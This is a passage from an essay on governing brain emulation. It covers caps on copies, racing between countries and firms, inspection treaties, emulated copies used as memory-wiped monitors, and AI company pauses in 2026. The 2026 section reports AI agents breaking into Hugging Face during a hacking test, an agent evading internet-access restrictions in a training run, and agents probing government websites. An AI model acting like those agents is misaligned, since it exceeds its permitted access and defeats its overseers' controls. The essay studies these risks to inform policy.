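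The cap also imposes a loss on everyone else. With this curve, buyers' net gain from the copies' work always equals what they pay for it, which is $100,000 an hour at a cap of 1,000 and $2 million an hour without one. Holding the cap at 1,000 for a year after running costs reached $5 would cost buyers about $17 billion, and some of those buyers would be patients who can't afford a doctor. Buyers lose very little if AI already does the same work cheaply. Otherwise, the loss grows every year that running costs fall and the cap stays fixed, so the automatic increases in the cap have to be large enough to keep up with falling costs.

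People who have died and exist only as stored scans have a better claim than either group, because they had a life and lost it. They need not compete with workers for places, because a schedule could let one instance of each dead person run outside the cap, as long as the instance sells no labour and somebody has paid for the computer.

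## Keeping to the schedule when a competitor can deploy first

When a regulator raises a cap on copies in stages, copies run abroad lower wages at home and make the effects of each stage harder to measure. More seriously, a country that limits itself to 5,000 copies while a rival runs millions might become too weak to make its own decisions, including how many copies to allow. Its leaders could foresee this and abandon the schedule before the rival had run a single copy.

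### Why one country's rules might not last

Shulman makes the argument in his paper on superorganisms. It runs:

1. A country could restrict copying within its own borders, though enforcement might be hard, and the restrictions would cost it a lot of output.
2. If economies full of emulations double every few weeks, a country without restrictions could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power.
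3. Other countries then drop their rules to keep up. Those that don't may lose the choice, because the leader can spread its values by influence or force, and with a large enough lead it could disarm everyone else.
4. Competition between countries therefore spreads whatever kind of emulation produces the most, unless some authority can control copying everywhere.

For the same reason, Bostrom doubts that any country could control selection alone. He adds that a government may scale back its policy as soon as it expects to lose. That expectation can weaken the policy even if the rival's programme later fails.

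Hanson sees the same pattern in history. People who took up farming or industry gained so much that they converted or displaced nearly everyone who kept to the older way of life. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that farming populations grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and says farmers soon made up most of humanity.

Industrialising late had more mixed results than adopting farming late. Japan began to industrialise in earnest around 1868, about a century after Britain, and by 1905 it had beaten Russia in a war. Many countries that industrialised later than Japan were colonies during that period. A country can survive coming second if it can catch up faster than the leader pulls away, which depends mostly on how fast the leader's economy doubles.

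### What a lead is worth

If two economies grow in the same way but one starts d months later, the leader is larger by a factor of 2^(d/T), where T is the doubling time in months.

| Doubling time | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 17 million |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 4 | 256 |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 15 years (today's world economy) | 1.004 | 1.02 | 1.1 |

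Hanson's article estimates a future doubling time of a week to a month, based on past jumps in growth of between 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. If doubling takes three months, a six-month lead allows 4-fold growth, compared with 64-fold if it takes one month.

The seven-month row is based on how fast the world's stock of AI chips has been growing. Emulations could not multiply much faster than that for long unless somebody found a way to run each one on fewer chips or to make chips much faster.

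Even the 64-fold figure overstates how far waiting sets a country back at first, because a new sector begins as a tiny part of an economy. Suppose emulations start by producing 0.1% as much as the rest of a country's economy, and that their output doubles every month while the rest stands still. Their output matches the rest after ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. The table compares that country with an identical one that starts six months later. Both economies have an initial size of about 1.

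| Months after the leader starts | Leader's economy | Late starter's economy | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 6% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 2-fold |
| 13 | 9.2 | 1.13 | 8-fold |
| 16 | 67 | 2.0 | 33-fold |
| 20 | 1,050 | 17 | 60-fold |

The late starter loses very little in the first six months and nearly everything over the next ten months, as ten doublings take place. With a seven-month doubling time, ten doublings take almost six years, and a six-month delay never leaves the late starter behind by more than a factor of 1.8.

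Even the starting point of 0.1% is a long way off. A copy that works around the clock for $50 an hour produces about $438,000 a year. Producing 0.1% of the output of a $30 trillion economy, roughly that of the United States, would take nearly 70,000 copies. At 20,000 chips each, they would need almost 70 times as many AI chips as exist today.

A small sector can still matter if a government uses it to develop weapons. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War, and produced a weapon that no other country had for four years. A thousand emulated weapons designers or hackers might shift the balance of power without showing up in the national accounts, so a government that watches only a rival's economic growth could notice the danger too late.

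A country loses little by waiting while a copy costs more than it earns, or while the supply of chips limits how fast copies can multiply. It also loses little if AI already does the same work for less, since a rival's emulations would then add hardly anything to the rival's growth. Waiting becomes ruinous once copies pay for themselves, their numbers double in weeks, and the waiting country needs more than a few doublings to respond.

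There might be some warning. If the next transition is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution was, Hanson estimates that the economy would be doubling yearly within three years of the first noticeable change, and would then perhaps grow a million-fold in two more. A six-month delay would leave an economy smaller by a factor of at most 1.4 during the first three years, but by a factor of about 32 on average during the next two. A government that waited for undeniable evidence of faster growth would have used up most of the years in which a delay has little effect.

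### How long a leader could stay ahead

In 2008 Hanson debated such questions online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and Shulman joined in. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson expected fierce competition and many leaks. He thought the first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell emulations, and the first to sell them might not be the first to make them cheap. A leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, he thought, but self-interest would discourage it from wrecking everybody else.

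Shulman thought no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm. He described a government that scans a few loyal experts, fills the country's data centres with copies of them, and uses their research to pull further ahead until it controls the planet. On the point about leaks, he noted that companies and armed forces often keep technical secrets for months and sometimes much longer.

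Whether a leak lets competitors catch up depends on how fast emulations double. If a secret lasts six months and emulations double every seven, competitors get the secret before the leader's emulations have doubled once. If they double every month, the leader's emulations have multiplied 64-fold by the time the secret leaks. The security rules that a careful government would impose on its own project also slow leaks, so they make whichever project comes first harder to catch.

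Shulman's feedback loop is weak at first. A project's knowledge grows in proportion to the number of researchers it can run, which is its number of chips multiplied by the number of researchers each chip supports. New knowledge then lets each chip support more researchers. A government with a tenth of the world's AI chips could run about 100 copies today, or the equivalent of 500 if each ran five times as fast as a person. A project large enough to emulate a human would already employ thousands of people, so the copies would speed it up only modestly. If a copy needed only 50 chips, the same government could run 40,000, and the loop would begin to matter.

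Hanson's deeper objection was that such races are partly self-fulfilling. In his words, "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists." He thought emulation was no more likely to produce a total war than other large, cost-cutting technologies, and he noted that governments tend to overrate the advantage of going first. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the technology. If progress is smooth, nobody can dominate, whatever people believe. If it is somewhat steep, one country pulls ahead unless countries share what they learn, and in that case beliefs do decide the outcome. If it contains cliffs, a single discovery can let one side take over even after years of sharing.

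Based on current hardware figures, emulation would spread gradually at first, then faster as copies got cheaper. The early years would therefore be the best time to reach an agreement, because no government would yet have much to gain by breaking it.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to finish first. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

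A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its precautions by a small amount ε, three things determine whether that pays:

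1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
3. It would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n), where s is the level of precaution and n is the number of teams. If μ/(e × n) is 1 or more, they take full precautions. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

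Armstrong and colleagues also solved two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where each knows every team's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, which means that skill can add twice as much to a score as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
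| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. Less obviously, more information about their own and their rivals' capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and one that knows a rival is close behind has reason to hurry.

More information or more teams can sometimes reduce the risk. When skill matters less (μ = 1) and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% if each team knows both teams' capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. When skill matters much more than precautions, extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that skimped on precautions.

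Armstrong and colleagues built the model for AI but think it also fits other technological races with a large prize for finishing first. For emulation, precautions would include testing for brain damage, securing the files and waiting until the readiness conditions are met. The value of μ would depend on which input came last. If every team were waiting for cheaper chips, skipping tests would gain a team very little. If the last obstacle were a model of how neurons learn, a team that released a poorly tested one could win by months.

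Two of the model's assumptions fit emulation badly. The first is that a disaster is equally bad for every team. But a flawed emulation suffers most from its own flaws, and a project that loses control of a file harms the whole world. A project that suffers only part of the damage will take more risks than the table shows. The model also assumes that the race ends when one team finishes, but a country that is second to emulate a brain can still copy, sell and catch up unless doubling times are very short.

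The result about information also needs care when applied to real governments. Teams in the model stay calm despite their ignorance because they know the range from which everyone's capability is drawn, but governments often fear the worst when they lack information. Around 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own quickly. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. Better information earlier would probably have slowed that race.

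### Coalitions, inspection and retaliation

Countries could reduce the number of teams by merging their projects. Armstrong and colleagues favour this, along with sharing discoveries and building trust. A coalition that controlled most of the inputs could then set the pace for everybody. Chips are the easiest input to control, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

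The coalition would need to control chip factories as well as most of the existing chips. If outsiders had a tenth of the chips, and their computing power doubled every month while the coalition's doubled every seven months, they would catch up in less than four months. They could do that only with new chips or better compression. The coalition would also need China to join. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China has invested heavily in making its own. Leaving out the most likely rival would give it a stronger reason to race, and might make the coalition look from outside like a plan to monopolise emulated labour.

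Inspection would let countries hold back without trusting one another, which is why Shulman, in the 2008 debate, preferred treaties backed by inspection to relying on the leader's good intentions. Two Cold War treaties show the difference inspection makes. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it but ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale from a defector in 1989. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Russian missile factory until 2001, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah.

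For emulation, the interval between inspections has to be shorter than the doubling time. If copies double every month, a country that hides ten of them after one yearly inspection could have 41,000 by the next. Permanent inspectors at the large data centres would solve this until compression made copies easy to hide elsewhere.

Inspectors would also learn how advanced each country's project was, and some of them would be spies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of knowledge leads teams to take more risks. A treaty could require inspectors to report only whether a site was over its limit, but they would still see more than they reported.

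Inspectors' findings carry some force if countries can retaliate against a breach by cutting off chips, refusing to buy the copies' work or sabotaging data centres. The threat works only while those countries are stronger than the offender, so at monthly doubling a coalition that debated sanctions for a year would be threatening a much larger power. Retaliating quickly is also dangerous. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed was part of a weapons programme. Iraq then began a larger secret programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A strike on a data centre might also kill thousands of copies who had no say in the breach.

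### Sharing the gains

A country that received part of a rival's profits would have less reason to race, which the model represents as lower enmity. With five teams and no information, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. In his reprinted debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed several things that have a similar effect among firms, such as owning shares in one another and depending on one another for supplies.

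A treaty could give every member a fixed share of licence fees wherever the copies ran, but the country that owes the shares may become strong enough to stop paying. Shulman noticed the same problem with private lending. If a project succeeded far beyond expectations, its lenders could no longer enforce the debt and would have to trust the borrower to repay. A safer arrangement would put some of the leading country's chips in other members' territory from the start, so that those members could switch them off.

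Sharing profits would also give every member government a reason to raise the cap early, much as auction revenue would tempt a finance ministry to keep the cap low. People or institutions with no share of the money would then need to defend the readiness conditions.

### Copies as inspectors

Shulman proposes a form of inspection that only emulation makes possible. He imagines two states that don't trust each other, each with a government staffed by copies of its own loyal people. The two states would set up joint monitoring teams as follows:

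1. Each team contains copies from both sides and runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering. The program's code is open for both sides to read.
2. All the members watch the same incoming data, and each has an independent way to warn the outside world of a breach.
3. Their messages are short and public, so that nobody can hide a code in them.
4. The states regularly return the members to an earlier saved state, so that they forget whatever else they saw.

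The fourth step lets a country admit a monitor to its most secret laboratory because the monitor, unlike a human inspector, will remember nothing afterwards except whether there was a breach.

Using copies as monitors would come too late to protect the first years of a schedule. At 20,000 chips per copy, putting four copies at each of 100 large data centres would take 8 million chips, 40% of the world's present stock. Giving everyone in the world a monitor, the ratio Shulman imagined for police, would take about eight million times the chips that now exist. Once a copy needs only 50 chips, 400 monitors could run on 20,000 chips in total, but by then copies would be easy to hide in places nobody monitors.

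The method also requires using copies as police and repeatedly returning them to a saved state, both of which a careful licence would forbid. Each government would have to build a loyal, self-erasing workforce before it could offer inspectors from it, and nothing would stop it from using the same workforce against its own citizens. The least dangerous version would use short-lived monitors that report one fact and have no power to arrest anyone, if legislatures could hold them to those limits.

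### A single authority

Bostrom proposes a singleton because only a body with no external competitors can sustain rules that reduce output. He says it could be a world government, an alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a widely shared moral code that could enforce itself. A singleton could leave most of life alone and permit experiments, since it could step in if one went badly. He thinks better surveillance or lie detection might make a singleton easier to create, and that a series of disasters might persuade countries to accept one.

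Bostrom leaves open whether anybody should work towards a singleton now, because he also fears a permanent tyranny. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in their debate. Yudkowsky thought that without some global control, future minds would waste most of their resources seizing and defending territory. He suggested that emulations might instead set up a shared constitution, controlled by majority vote. Hanson was wary of the war it might take to create a singleton.

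When a copy needs only a rack or two of hardware, even an alliance that regulated only copying would need the power to search any building in the world to reliably stop unregistered copies. An alliance that limited itself to large data centres and chip factories would be far less frightening. It would miss some copies, but I think that is acceptable, since a few thousand hidden copies would not give a country a preponderance of power unless they were doing military work.

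### Restraint among AI companies in 2026

AI companies offer the closest current test of a commitment to delay, because each fears that pausing will let another pull ahead. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

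The company weakened its promise because of what rivals might do during a pause, which is a small-scale example of Bostrom's anticipatory retreat. If every company followed the same rule, only the front-runner could pause, and it would have to resume once the others caught up.

OpenAI did pause after accidents of its own. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. OpenAI itself decided how long to wait and when its safeguards were good enough.

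A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got round restrictions on its internet access, and that OpenAI had then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the company had also shelved a model planned for October. No public report of a restart had appeared by 7 October.

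Competitors did not join OpenAI's second pause. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. The pause began after an accident and, as far as outsiders can tell, has lasted because OpenAI doesn't yet trust its own controls. No rival promised to wait, and so far no rival's release has visibly ended the pause.

That is mildly encouraging, but these pauses set the companies back very little. If a rival's capability doubled every seven months, as the stock of chips does, a two-week pause would leave a company about 5% behind. After a year's pause, the rival would have more than three times the company's capability, and the sample schedule for emulations takes about eight years to reach open release. The companies have shown that they can stop for weeks after a frightening incident, but that is weak evidence about whether anyone would wait for years to prevent one.

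Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed more lasting measures on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. A company can admit evaluators with little disadvantage whatever its rivals do, but coordinating the pace works only if they agree. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

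On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that no court can enforce. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures resemble the resident inspectors that an emulation licence would need, but they don't commit any company to wait for another.

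On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The United States and China agreed in late September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and are due to hold their next exchange by November. Neither the appointment nor the channel yet lets one country check whether the other has paused.

This case is also easier than emulation in one respect, because most of the companies answer to the same government, which could order them all to stop on the same day. Countries racing to copy emulations would have no government above them to do that.

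### Writing the rival into the schedule

A schedule that makes no provision for rivals will probably be abandoned at the first credible report that one has deployed emulations. Legislators could decide how the cap on emulations should change before such a report frightens anyone. The simplest rule would let the cap rise to some fraction of the rival's count.

Whether such a rule prevents a race depends on how many copies it allows each country relative to its rival. Suppose two countries each insist on having 10% more copies than the other. Starting from 5,000, one goes to 5,500, the other answers with 6,050, and after 24 such steps the number is about ten times where it began. Matching one for one has the same result if each side overestimates the other by 10%, as the American experience with missiles suggests it might. If each country allows itself only half of what the other has, neither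 can push the other upwards. But a country following that rule would have half as many copies as a rival with no rule, about the same gap as a one-month lead when copies double monthly. Many governments would find that hard to accept, though it is far better than being behind by a factor of 64.

Only the size of the cap should change in response to a rival. The conditions on consent, deletion, security and the power to suspend a project cost money, but they hardly slow growth once they are in place. Dropping the security rules to save time would be especially foolish, because the rival might then steal the emulations and add them to its own.

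The rule also works only if the country can act on it quickly. It would need stored scans, tested software and enough chips to increase its number of emulations within weeks. To a rival, those preparations would look like preparations to break the agreement, and the readier each country was, the less warning the other would have of a breach. A treaty body could hold one of the keys needed to start each stored emulation and release that key when inspectors confirmed a breach. But a government that thought the body was too slow would be tempted to keep unregistered files that needed no key.

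Somebody also has to establish that the rival has deployed. Firms that want a higher cap will be the first to report foreign copies, and intelligence agencies tend to be blamed more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. The trigger should therefore depend on evidence that outsiders can examine, such as electricity use at known sites, chip deliveries and unexplained falls in the price of the work that copies do. None of these would reveal a few hundred copies in a military laboratory, so the rule would respond much better to a rival's economic use of copies than to its military use.
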